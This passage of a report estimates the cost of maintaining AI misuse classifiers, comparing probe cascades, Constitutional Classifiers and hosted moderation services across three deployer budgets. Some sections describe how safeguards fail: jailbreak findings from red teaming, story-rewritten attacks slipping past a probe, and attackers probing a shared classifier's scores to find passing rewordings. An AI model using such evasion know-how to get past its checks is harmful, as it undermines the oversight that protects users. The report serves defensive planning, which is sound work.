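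In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the combined score is −0.25. The system blocks at 0 or above, so the reply goes through. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month of live traffic, the system refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on to the classifier.

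Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. They would have found one or two serious weaknesses at the two-stage cascade's rate, so this result doesn't show that the final design is stronger than the cascade. There is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The three versions that do so had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older pair's rate. However, the versions guarded different Claude models, and experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

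The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. At 10 million queries a day, that adds 1,400 refusals.

### Forty times cheaper, or 1%

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final design as 40 times cheaper, but they are comparing it with the exchange classifier, the most expensive version (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). It is about 29 times cheaper than the older pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the cost as roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. The figures agree if the older pair added 23.7%, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did:

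3.5% × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%.

The announcement also says that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final design with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

The cascade formula explains how the cost can be so low. If the probe is nearly free, 5.5% of traffic goes to the second classifier, and that classifier costs 10% as much as writing a reply, the average is

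0 + 0.055 × 10% = 0.55% of the cost of a reply.

Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the second classifier, which uses the same amount of computing whichever model it guards. On a model that costs a fifth as much to run, the same classifier would add 4% or 5%. Small companies often run small models, so checking can take a larger share of their computing even if they copy the design exactly.

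The saving also depends on *p*. If users start asking more questions that resemble attacks and the probe sends 11% of traffic to the second classifier instead of 5.5%, the cost of checking doubles. A company can reduce the cost by raising the probe's threshold, but then more attacks will get past the probe without reaching the second classifier. If the probe forwards 90% of attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of all attacks.

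Google DeepMind's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges them from a written prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that this arrangement made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. But when another model rewrote attack requests as stories, the researchers' chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A disguised request that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches Flash.

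### Probes compared with full classifiers

Anthropic had compared ways to check requests using less compute a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. They also tried retraining a copy of only the guarded model's last layer to act as a classifier, while the original model answers users unchanged.

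| Method | Approximate cost, as a share of running the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

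Some of these costs are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

The two cheapest probes use the same training but combine the token scores differently. In a long prompt, a simple average hides one dangerous sentence among thousands of harmless words. The moving average weights the latest token's score and the previous average equally, and the system uses its highest value, so a short dangerous passage can still raise the score. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement.

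Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But the prompts used came from human attackers who had been trying to beat other classifiers. The later red teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ is stronger evidence, because those testers were attacking a system that contained a probe.

### Costs on a working server

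Counting operations leaves out the time a server spends moving data and waiting for scores. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the full effect at the AI company Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, the company's model. The server holds back each token until the probe has scored it.

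In one test, Beam ran on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those processors, the server produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%. But that setup uses 25% more processors for almost the same output, so each processor produces about a fifth less text on average. A company would need to share the extra processor among several servers to make this economical.

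The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general model working from written instructions. Alfano and colleagues set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught 65%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 0.56% at the 5% limit, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. A company that blocked users based on the probe alone would interrupt about one harmless coding session in 180, so it would do better to pass flagged sessions to a second classifier.

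Other kinds of monitoring still use much more computing. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which has a different purpose from screening customers' requests, adds about 20% to computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

### Who can use a probe

Fine-tuners and companies that run open-weight models can train probes because they can read the model's internal activity. Reflection AI provides instructions for using its probe with vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to run such models. The probe covers only cyber misuse and works only with Beam, so a company with a different model has to train its own.

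A customer of a hosted model can't use a probe or retrain the last layer, but it can add a classifier that reads text. The cascade formula still applies. If a small classifier costs a third as much as a larger one and passes on 10% of traffic, the two together cost less than half as much as running the larger one on every request. The customer won't get the overhead near 1% that way unless its classifiers are tiny compared with the hosted model. The laboratory can also use self-assessment, which takes little compute in Zhang and colleagues' version because it reuses the conversation already in the model's memory.

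### Whether cheap checking makes upkeep cheap

Cheaper checking saves money in proportion to traffic. A company that spends $100 million a year running its model would save about $22.7 million if the cost of checking fell from 23.7% of that amount to 1%. A company that spends $100,000 would save about $22,700, which wouldn't pay for even a half-time engineer in most rich countries.

Low overhead also makes updates safer, because running a new classifier in shadow deployment for a week adds only about another 1% to that week's computing. The same trial would have added almost a quarter with the first Constitutional Classifiers.

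The cost of finding attacks and testing against them stays the same. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for hired testers, the 1,736 hours spent on the final design would cost about $260,000, more than eleven times the smaller company's yearly saving. Anthropic paid bounties instead, capped at $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues say that regular human red teaming "remains essential", because a company that tests only on machine-made attacks may end up with a classifier that does well on little else.

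Labelling the training data can also take a lot of computing. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on about a million labelled passages from 52,000 conversations, and its accuracy was still improving as they added more. Labelling each passage took several calls to a language model, so the labelling may well have taken more computing than the training. Simpler probes may need fewer labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on only about a quarter of their training examples and found that adding more didn't help.

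A cascade with a probe also has more parts to maintain than a single classifier. The company has to retest the probe, the second classifier, both thresholds and the weights in the combined score after every update. If a new guarded model makes the probe's scores drift upwards, the probe will send more harmless traffic to the second classifier. Users may not notice, because the second classifier clears most of those requests, so the company should track *p* as well as error rates.

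## A yearly budget for three sizes of deployer

No AI laboratory appears to publish its total spending on keeping its classifiers current. The budgets below are this report's estimates, which combine prices from 2025 and 2026 with guesses about how much of each item a deployer buys. Amounts are in US dollars unless another currency is given.

Some upkeep costs are nearly fixed: engineers, on-call cover, red teaming, bounties, labeling, retraining, and test sets. Blocking a new jailbreak takes about the same work whether a service has a thousand users or a hundred million. Other costs grow with use, namely computing, human review, and the business lost when a classifier blocks harmless requests.

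### The cost of one request

The average cost of protecting one request is

*F*/*V* + *c* + *r* × *k* + *f* × *w*,

where *F* is the year's fixed costs, *V* is the number of requests that year, *c* is the computing cost of checking one request, *r* is the share of requests that a person reviews, *k* is the cost of one review, *f* is the false positive rate and *w* is the cost of a wrong block. Strictly, *f* applies only to harmless requests, but almost all requests are harmless.

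Suppose a company has fixed costs of $1 million and a billion requests a year. Checking a request costs $0.0002, people review one request in 20,000 at $2 each, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests at a cost of 10 cents each. The total is

$0.001 + $0.0002 + $0.0001 + $0.0001 = $0.0014 per request.

For a smaller company with ten million requests a year, the first term rises to $0.10 and the other three stay the same. This company pays about 70 times as much per request as the larger one for the same protection.

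### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year to people who build its misuse classifiers, according to its job advertisement *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, last updated August 2026). Other companies often pay less. The listing of Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) on the job site Fast AI Jobs gives a median of $300,000 for 92 research engineers' salaries, which range from $100,000 to $500,000. The budgets add a guessed 30% for employers' taxes, benefits and equipment, and leave out company shares. An engineer on $300,000 then costs $390,000 a year, or $195 an hour.

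Expert labelling is cheaper by the hour. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and grade AI systems, pays them $86 an hour on average, according to Fortune (2026). *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, by gadallon, quotes listings that pay $60 to $80 an hour for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and $200 for physicians. Average pay for AI training work of all kinds is about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, and the simplest labelling pays as little as $12.

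The customer pays more than the labeller receives. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that contractors get 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend. An expert paid $86 an hour therefore costs the customer about $123 to $143 an hour ($86 ÷ 0.70 to $86 ÷ 0.60). At the same markup, an hour of ordinary labelling costs $44 to $52.

The price of renting a processor depends on the seller and the contract. Nvidia's H100, which can run most guard models, cost $2.95 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025, updated in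 October 2026). The most expensive cloud providers charge about $12.29 (Narahari, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, 2026).

These prices can also rise quickly. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Even so, an H100 at $2.95 an hour costs about $25,800 a year, so a company could rent 15 for the cost of one engineer.

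Most red-team prices come from companies that sell the service. *AI Red Teaming Cost & ROI* (Cabirou, 2026) lists AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 for a contract of two to four weeks and AU$3,000 to AU$15,000 a month for continuous testing. At an assumed 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, that is $10,500 to $56,000 for a contract and $2,100 to $10,500 a month for continuous testing. If one tester works full time on the contract, the rate is $131 to $350 an hour, so the $150 assumed earlier is near the bottom. Prices at infosecge, a small security firm, start at $8,000. These prices are for testing business chatbots and agents. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons needs rarer skills and probably costs more.

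Reviewers' pay varies the most. TBIJ (2025), a British non-profit news organisation, reports that Meta's outsourced moderators in Ghana earn a base wage of £65 a month. Accenture's *Tier 2 User Safety and Risk Operations Agent* offers $19.23 an hour, presumably in Canadian dollars, for reviewing misuse of a leading AI platform from an office in Ontario. *Content Moderator*, a listing republished by Steph (2026), offered $25 an hour for a contract moderator in the United States.

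Agencies in the Philippines charge $8 to $14 an hour for text and image review, according to PITON-Global's *Content Moderation Outsourcing Philippines*, while agencies listed on the business directory Clutch charge an average of $50 to $99 an hour. If a review takes five minutes, which is a guess, it costs between 67 cents and $8.25. A general reviewer can recognise a romance scam but usually can't tell whether an answer about virology would help someone make a weapon. Judging that usually takes an expert, whose time costs $10 to $12 for five minutes.

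The cost of a wrong block is a pure guess. Many users reword the request, but a few may cancel. If one wrong block in a thousand loses a customer who would have paid another $100, the average cost is 10 cents. At one in a hundred, it is $1.

The budgets use these prices:

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety engineer, per year | $455,000 | $650,000 | Anthropic's advertised pay plus a guessed 30% |
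| Engineer elsewhere, per year | $130,000 | $390,000 | Lowest and median listed pay plus a guessed 30% |
| Expert labelling, per hour | $123 | $143 | Average pay plus the agency's share |
| Ordinary labelling, per hour | $44 | $52 | Average pay plus the same share |
| H100, per hour | $2.35 | $5.97 | One-year contract; reserved cloud capacity |
| Red-team contract | $8,000 | $56,000 | Sellers' prices and an assumed exchange rate |
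| One human review | $0.67 | $8.25 | Agency rates and a guessed five minutes |
| One wrong block | $0.10 | $1.00 | Guess |

### What each deployer buys

The frontier laboratory in this estimate receives 100 billion requests a year and covers eight harm areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The mid-sized company runs an open-weight model, receives a billion requests and covers three areas. The two-person fine-tuner receives ten million requests and covers one. All these numbers are guesses.

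Sangfor's experience gives some idea of the staff needed. It faced 15 new threats in two months, a rate of 90 a year. Before it automated the work, its team could handle only three or four a month, according to Ming and colleagues. At 90 hours each, handling 90 threats by hand would take 8,100 hours a year, or about four full-time people. The mid-sized company's budget therefore covers two engineers in the low estimate, which assumes an automated process, and six in the high one.

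The laboratory's estimate is based on 50 to 150 engineers and researchers. This range is a guess, because Anthropic gave no headcount for its work on Fable 5's safeguards. In the low estimate for the fine-tuner, 200 hours a year go to the classifier, with 150 spent reading public reports and 50 on monthly updates. In the high estimate, one founder spends half the year on it.

The laboratory employs five to ten more people to provide round-the-clock cover. The mid-sized company pays an engineer, at a guess, $500 to $2,000 a week to answer alerts at night. The fine-tuner has no round-the-clock cover, because each founder would have to be on duty 84 hours a week.

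The laboratory buys 10,000 to 40,000 hours of red teaming at $150 an hour. The mid-sized company pays for continuous testing and, in the high estimate, adds one large contract. The fine-tuner buys one contract a year. The bounty figures for all three are guesses.

The cost of training labels depends on how many examples people check. Sangfor's system has three language models write about 4,000 examples for each update. If a person spends two minutes on every tenth example, checking an update takes 13 hours and costs about $590 to $690 at ordinary labelling rates. The mid-sized company makes 90 updates a year, and in the high estimate it uses experts to check them. The fine-tuner makes 12 updates a year in the low estimate and 90 in the high estimate. The laboratory buys 1,000 to 5,000 hours of expert time for each harm area.

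The retraining estimate assumes that the mid-sized company uses between one and eight H100s for a day and spends $100 on having models write the examples, so each update costs about $160 to $1,250. The fine-tuner uses one H100, and the laboratory uses between 100,000 and a million H100-hours a year. The hours and the $100 are guesses.

The harmless prompts in a monthly test cost little to check because only the highest-scoring ones affect the threshold. One person can read the top 100 of a 10,000-prompt sample in about two hours. Attacks cost more because an expert has to judge whether each reply would help an attacker. At ten minutes each, 300 replies a month take 600 hours a year and cost $74,000 to $86,000 for each harm area.

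A deployer can lower the cost to about $7,400 to $8,600 by having a language model grade the replies and an expert check a tenth of them. The two smaller deployers do this in their low estimates. The laboratory has experts check every reply, and in its high estimate it tests 1,500 attacks a month in each area.

### What the traffic costs

A mid-sized company can estimate its computing needs from the size of its guard model. Suppose the model has eight billion parameters and an average request and reply contain 2,000 tokens. Checking them takes

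2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 trillion operations.

If an H100 manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is a guess, it can check 12 or 13 requests a second. A billion requests a year averages 32 a second. If peak traffic is three times the average, the company needs eight H100s. With a probe that passes on only 10% of traffic, it needs one H100 and a spare. The cost is therefore between $41,000 and $418,000 a year.

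Even computing, whose cost is supposed to grow with use, is more expensive per request for a small deployer. The fine-tuner receives about one request a second at its busiest, but it has to rent a whole processor unless the guard model can share the one that runs its main model. At $2.95 an hour, a dedicated H100 adds 0.26 cents to each of its requests, about 12 times the 0.02 cents at the mid-sized company with eight H100s.

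The laboratory's checks add 1% to the cost of running its model, assumed to be between half a cent and two cents per request.

People review one request in 100,000 at the laboratory, one in 20,000 at the mid-sized company and one in 10,000 at the fine-tuner. The smaller deployers review a larger share because they would otherwise see very few cases. The laboratory wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' final design flagged live traffic. The mid-sized company wrongly blocks 0.1%, which is a guess. The fine-tuner has fewer examples to learn from and wrongly blocks 0.38%, the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

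### The three budgets

| Yearly cost | Frontier laboratory | Mid-sized company | Two-person fine-tuner | Main guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | $22.8–97.5 million | $780,000–2.34 million | $13,000–195,000 | Staff numbers and hours |
| On-call cover | $2.3–6.5 million | $26,000–104,000 | None | Staff numbers and allowances |
| Red teaming | $1.5–6 million | $25,000–182,000 | $8,000–56,000 | Amount of testing |
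| Bounties | $0.2–2 million | $0–50,000 | $0–5,000 | All figures |
| Training labels | $1–5.7 million | $53,000–172,000 | $7,000–62,000 | Hours of checking |
| Retraining | $0.2–6 million | $14,000–112,000 | $2,000–22,000 | Processor hours |
| Test sets | $0.6–3.4 million | $22,000–257,000 | $7,000–86,000 | Minutes per attack |
| **All fixed costs** | **$28.6–127.1 million** | **$920,000–3.22 million** | **$37,000–426,000** | |
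| Computing | $5–20 million | $41,000–418,000 | $2,000–52,000 | Length and cost of a request |
| Human review | $0.7–8.3 million | $33,000–413,000 | $1,000–8,000 | Share reviewed, time per case |
| Harmless requests lost | $5–50 million | $100,000–1 million | $4,000–38,000 | Cost of a wrong block |
| **Total** | **$39.3–205.4 million** | **$1.09–5.05 million** | **$44,000–524,000** | |
| **Cost per request** | **0.04–0.21 cents** | **0.11–0.50 cents** | **0.44–5.2 cents** | |

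Real budgets could fall outside these ranges. A deployer is unlikely to pay the lowest or the highest price for everything, but the guesses about staff could be further off than any of the prices. The mid-sized company's high estimate also counts some labelling twice, because Sangfor's hours per threat already included labelling.

Engineers are the largest cost for all three deployers, in both the low and the high estimates. Unlike the other costs, lost requests never appear on a bill, so a company that looks only at its invoices would leave them out and set its threshold too low.

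The fine-tuner pays 11 to 25 times as much per request as the laboratory and gets much weaker protection. It covers one harm area, has nobody responding at night and, in the low estimate, updates the classifier only once a month. If it bought the mid-sized company's cheapest set of fixed items for $920,000, those items alone would cost 9.2 cents per request.

If each deployer earned two cents per request, the laboratory would spend 2% to 10% of its income on upkeep, and the mid-sized company 5% to 25%. The fine-tuner would earn $200,000 a year, and upkeep would cost 22% of that in the low estimate and more than 200% in the high estimate.

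### How often attacks change

If the mid-sized company faced 180 new attacks a year instead of 90, an automated process like Sangfor's would add about $35,000 in engineers' time. Labels and retraining would add at least another $67,000. Doing the extra updates by hand would take 3,600 to 8,100 hours, or $700,000 to $1.6 million at an engineer's rate, though the real cost would be somewhat lower because labellers would do part of the work for less.

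A company can save money on training runs by collecting attacks for a month and training on all of them at once, but attackers can use each new method until the next update. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard blocked as few as 12% of attacks of one type it hadn't seen in training. When a classifier misses that many, an attacker has plenty of time to succeed before a monthly update.

Fewer attacks wouldn't save the fine-tuner much money. In its low estimate, all 12 updates cost only about $12,000, including about four hours of work on each. Reading the reports costs nearly another $10,000, and the fine-tuner has to read them even in months when nothing new appears.

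### How many harms the classifier covers

Each additional harm area needs its own test attacks, and someone has to decide what the classifier should allow. The tests alone cost $7,400 to $86,000 a year for each area. If the fine-tuner covered four areas instead of one, the extra tests would add at least $22,000 to its low estimate of $44,000.

Rules for dangerous subjects cost much more. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology classifier. If four engineers spent six weeks on the revision and outside experts spent 300 hours, it cost roughly $250,000 to $340,000. The staffing figures are guesses, but even a quarter of that cost would exceed the fine-tuner's entire low budget.

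A small deployer can save the most by covering only the harms its product makes more likely. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to write dating profiles has good reason to test for romance scams every month. It would get less from a monthly biology test that it can't afford to run properly, although its model may still answer dangerous biology questions.

### How much of the work AI agents can do

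AI agents have already cut the staff time for a typical update at Sangfor by at least 95%, to about two hours. People first confirm that a threat is real. The agents then write the examples, check them, train the classifier and decide whether it needs another round. People take over if the agents fail.

In the mid-sized company's high estimate, this would eliminate four of the six engineering jobs and save $1.56 million, about 31% of the total. If agents later took over half the work of the other two engineers, the company would save another $390,000. In the low estimate, that would cut its fixed costs to $530,000. A company with ten million requests would still pay 5.3 cents per request for the same programme.

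Sangfor's agents failed on one threat in 15, which would be six out of 90 in a year. If each took 40 to 90 hours to fix by hand, the six would take 240 to 540 hours, compared with 168 hours for the other 84 combined. A large company can spare that time, but the fine-tuner would probably have to leave some of the six unfixed or cover them with a crude text filter.

The agents also need Sangfor's staff to give them a description of each new technique and at least 30 examples, which the staff collect from customers, their own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. For new kinds of harm, the system also groups unusual conversations by meaning and alerts the staff when a group reaches 30 conversations.

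If a new method appears once in every 10 million requests, as assumed earlier, the fine-tuner would see one example a year and need 30 years to collect enough. It would have to get examples from outside or use a technique like Peng and colleagues', which starts with a single example.

### What fewer wrong blocks are worth

Suppose a better classifier cuts the laboratory's false positive rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. This would prevent 330 million wrong blocks a year. Even at 10 cents per block, that saves $33 million, more than all the fixed costs in the laboratory's low estimate. The laboratory therefore has a commercial reason to pay for upkeep, even if it ignores the harm that attackers could do.

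The same improvement prevents 33,000 wrong blocks at the fine-tuner, which saves $3,300 at 10 cents each. That would pay for about 17 hours of an engineer's time at $195 an hour. The fine-tuner would save more money by raising the threshold, which is free but lets more attacks through.

### What would bring upkeep within a fine-tuner's reach

The fine-tuner's high estimate of $524,000 pays for 90 updates a year and a full monthly test in one harm area. Some changes would lower the cost without reducing the number of updates or test attacks:

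| Change | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a ready-made automated update process | $195,000 | $64,000 | $131,000 |
| Have a model grade test replies and an expert check a tenth | $86,000 | $9,000 | $77,000 |
| Check 40 training examples per update instead of 400 | $62,000 | $6,000 | $56,000 |
| Run the guard model on the main model's processor | $52,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
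| Use automated red teaming and a small contract | $56,000 | $8,000 | $48,000 |

The first row allows two hours for each of the 90 updates and 150 hours a year for reading reports, but no time for repairing failed updates. The last row leaves out the computing costs of automated red teaming because Anthropic hasn't published what its system costs to run.

Together, the changes would cut the total to $162,000, or 1.6 cents per request. The fine-tuner still couldn't afford that on an income of $200,000. Using fewer people to check labels and grades would also let more mistakes into the training data and test results.

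Of the remaining cost, $114,000 is fixed and covers engineers' time, red teaming, bounties, labels, retraining and test sets. The other $48,000 grows with use. If the fine-tuner's traffic grew tenfold, the fixed cost per request would fall from 1.1 cents to 0.11 cents. But a newly launched company can't count on growing that much before attackers find it.

If ten fine-tuners split the same fixed costs equally, each would pay $11,400 toward them, and its total cost would be about $59,000, or about 30% of the assumed income. Most of that total comes from wrong blocks at $1 each. If a wrong block cost 10 cents instead, the total would fall to about $25,000. Each company would still have to choose its own threshold and test the shared classifier on its own traffic, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller.

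## Using a hosted moderation service

A deployer using a hosted moderation service sends each request or reply to a classifier run by another company and gets back a verdict or a set of scores. The provider spreads the fixed costs of the classifier, including engineers, training data and updates, over all its customers. Each customer may also benefit from what the provider learns when attackers target the others.

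The deployer still has to decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks text and images, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. If a check fails, the endpoint returns an error, and the developer has to choose between blocking the reply and sending it unchecked. If a developer streams a reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so the developer has to hold back the whole reply until then to stop harmful text from reaching the user.

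### What the main services cover

Microsoft and Amazon charge by length, in blocks of up to 1,000 characters that Microsoft calls text records and Amazon calls text units. Microsoft's free tier includes 5,000 records a month. Its paid price was $0.38 per 1,000 records in August 2025, according to a volunteer moderator's reply to *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (Dziaugys, 2025). That is about half the $0.75 launch price announced in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023).

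Amazon cut the price of its content filters by 80% in December 2024, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the same price in May 2026. European customers may pay more, since AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 on its European site.

| Service | Price for text | Harms with their own category | Languages |
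|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free, within rate limits | Harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content, violence | Better accuracy than the previous model across 40 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 records | Hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence | Several |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | Hate, insults, misconduct, sexual content, violence, attacks on the prompt | Up to 60 |

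The language figures for OpenAI come from its notes on its 2024 model, and those for Amazon come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

None of the three has a category for biological or cyber misuse. OpenAI's closest category is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts, with shoplifting as the example. It might well catch a plain request for ransomware, but ransomware and shoplifting would share a score, so a developer can't set a stricter threshold for ransomware. Mistral, a French AI company, launched a moderation service in 2024 with a similarly broad category for dangerous and criminal content.

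Customers can add their own categories of harm for a service to detect. Amazon lets them describe topics to block, and Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains how to train a custom category on uploaded examples. Someone has to write the descriptions or find the examples, and revise them as attacks change. For biology, this requires the expert work that a small company hoped to avoid by using a hosted service.

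Anthropic's classifiers cover biological and cyber misuse, which are among the harms that worry governments most, but they protect only Anthropic's own models. A company that runs an open-weight model can get hate and violence filters from general moderation services, but it has to look elsewhere for biological and cyber filters.

### Data terms and version changes

A provider can learn from attacks on its customers only if it keeps some of what they send. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on text from customers of its developer platform unless they opted in. Terms like these protect the customers' users but leave the provider with less material for finding new attacks. A deployer should find out how long the provider keeps text, who can read it and whether the provider trains on it. The terms can change later. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, for example, overrode its contracts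 with some business customers.

Providers usually update their classifiers without asking customers. OpenAI plans to upgrade its endpoint continuously and warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them. OpenAI recommends omni-moderation-latest in its guide, a name that stays the same when the model behind it changes. It introduced that model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). AWS updates Guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing.

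An unannounced update to a hosted service can greatly change what it flags. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017, scores comments for toxicity, meaning roughly how rude or abusive they are. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A website that blocked similar text at a fixed threshold would have blocked about half as much after the update, even if its traffic stayed the same.

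Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it couldn't announce all of them there. A customer can check for changes by saving a few thousand prompts with their scores and resubmitting the prompts every month. If the scores have changed, the customer can reset its threshold before users notice.

### When a paid service is cheaper

The mid-sized company in the yearly budget handles a billion requests a year. With 2,000 tokens in an average request and reply, and about four characters per token, each exchange has 8,000 characters, or eight text units. Amazon would charge

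8 × $0.00015 = $0.0012 per exchange,

or $1.2 million a year before any discount.

A hosted service wouldn't eliminate all the company's fixed costs. Suppose it keeps one engineer, the on-call cover and the monthly tests, and stops paying for everything else. It then saves $482,000 a year in the low estimate and $2.47 million in the high one. The two options cost the same at a yearly volume of

*V* = *S* ÷ (*p* − *c*),

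where *S* is the fixed cost saved, *p* is the service's price per exchange and *c* is what the company would spend on computing to check one exchange itself. The budget puts *c* between 0.004 and 0.042 cents.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Price per exchange | 0.12 cents | 0.30 cents |
| Bill for a billion exchanges | $1.2 million | $3.04 million |
| Break-even volume, low upkeep estimate | 420 million a year | 160 million a year |
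| Break-even volume, high upkeep estimate | 3.2 billion a year | 940 million a year |

Below the break-even volume, a hosted service is cheaper than maintaining a classifier in-house. At a billion requests, Microsoft's service costs more than in-house upkeep in both estimates. Amazon's costs less, unless the company's upkeep costs fall in roughly the lowest third of the range.

The length of the text affects these results as much as the price does. If the company checked only its users' requests, and each was under 1,000 characters, Amazon's bill would drop to $150,000. Checking a 20,000-token coding session just once would cost 1.2 cents. If the company used Amazon's filters as the second stage of a cascade and sent them only 10% of its traffic, the bill would drop to $120,000, but the company would have to maintain the first stage itself.

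The fine-tuner's ten million requests would cost $12,000 a year at Amazon, or 6% of its assumed income, and $30,400 at Microsoft. Both are less than the $37,000 of fixed costs in its own low estimate. OpenAI's endpoint is free, so the fine-tuner would pay for another service only if, for example, it needed custom topics or had more traffic than OpenAI's rate limits allow.

This comparison accounts for price but not protection. The mid-sized company's budget covers three harm areas it chooses. If one of them is cyber misuse, the $1.2 million for Amazon's service doesn't include a filter designed for it.

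### Who gains from a hosted service

In a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI wrote that it offers its moderation tool for free to help developers prevent abuse. The tool also helps OpenAI sell its models. Developers who use an OpenAI model can now get moderation scores in the same request that produces the reply, while those who use a rival's model have to send a separate request. The traffic is also useful to OpenAI if the terms allow the company to use it.

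The owner of a popular classifier can also influence what other people count as harm. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their feeds when toxic posts were removed, which suggests that such posts often keep people reading.

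Developers who use Perspective adopt its mistakes along with its definition of toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filtered training text with such a classifier could remove harmless writing about gay people. If the developer then used the same classifier to grade the finished model, the model might get a better score because of the omission.

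A provider bears little of the loss when its classifier wrongly blocks a customer's users. Amazon charges for each text unit even when the classification is wrong. If its filters wrongly blocked 0.1% of the mid-sized company's requests, and each wrong block cost the company 10 cents, the company would lose $100,000 and Amazon would still collect $1.2 million. The provider loses money only if customers notice the errors and leave. Customers can't notice most errors without testing, and a company that has outsourced its moderation may not want to keep paying people to test it.

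Shared classifiers also fail together. If 1,000 companies each run a different classifier, and a new attack has a 5% chance of getting past any one of them, the attack will work at about 50 companies. If all 1,000 use the same hosted classifier, there is a 95% chance that the attack works nowhere and a 5% chance that it works everywhere.

The average is 50 companies in both cases, but attackers can improve their odds against the shared classifier. Anyone can open an account with a public service and test rewordings there without the target companies seeing them. OpenAI's endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for every category, so an attacker can see whether each new wording gets closer to passing.

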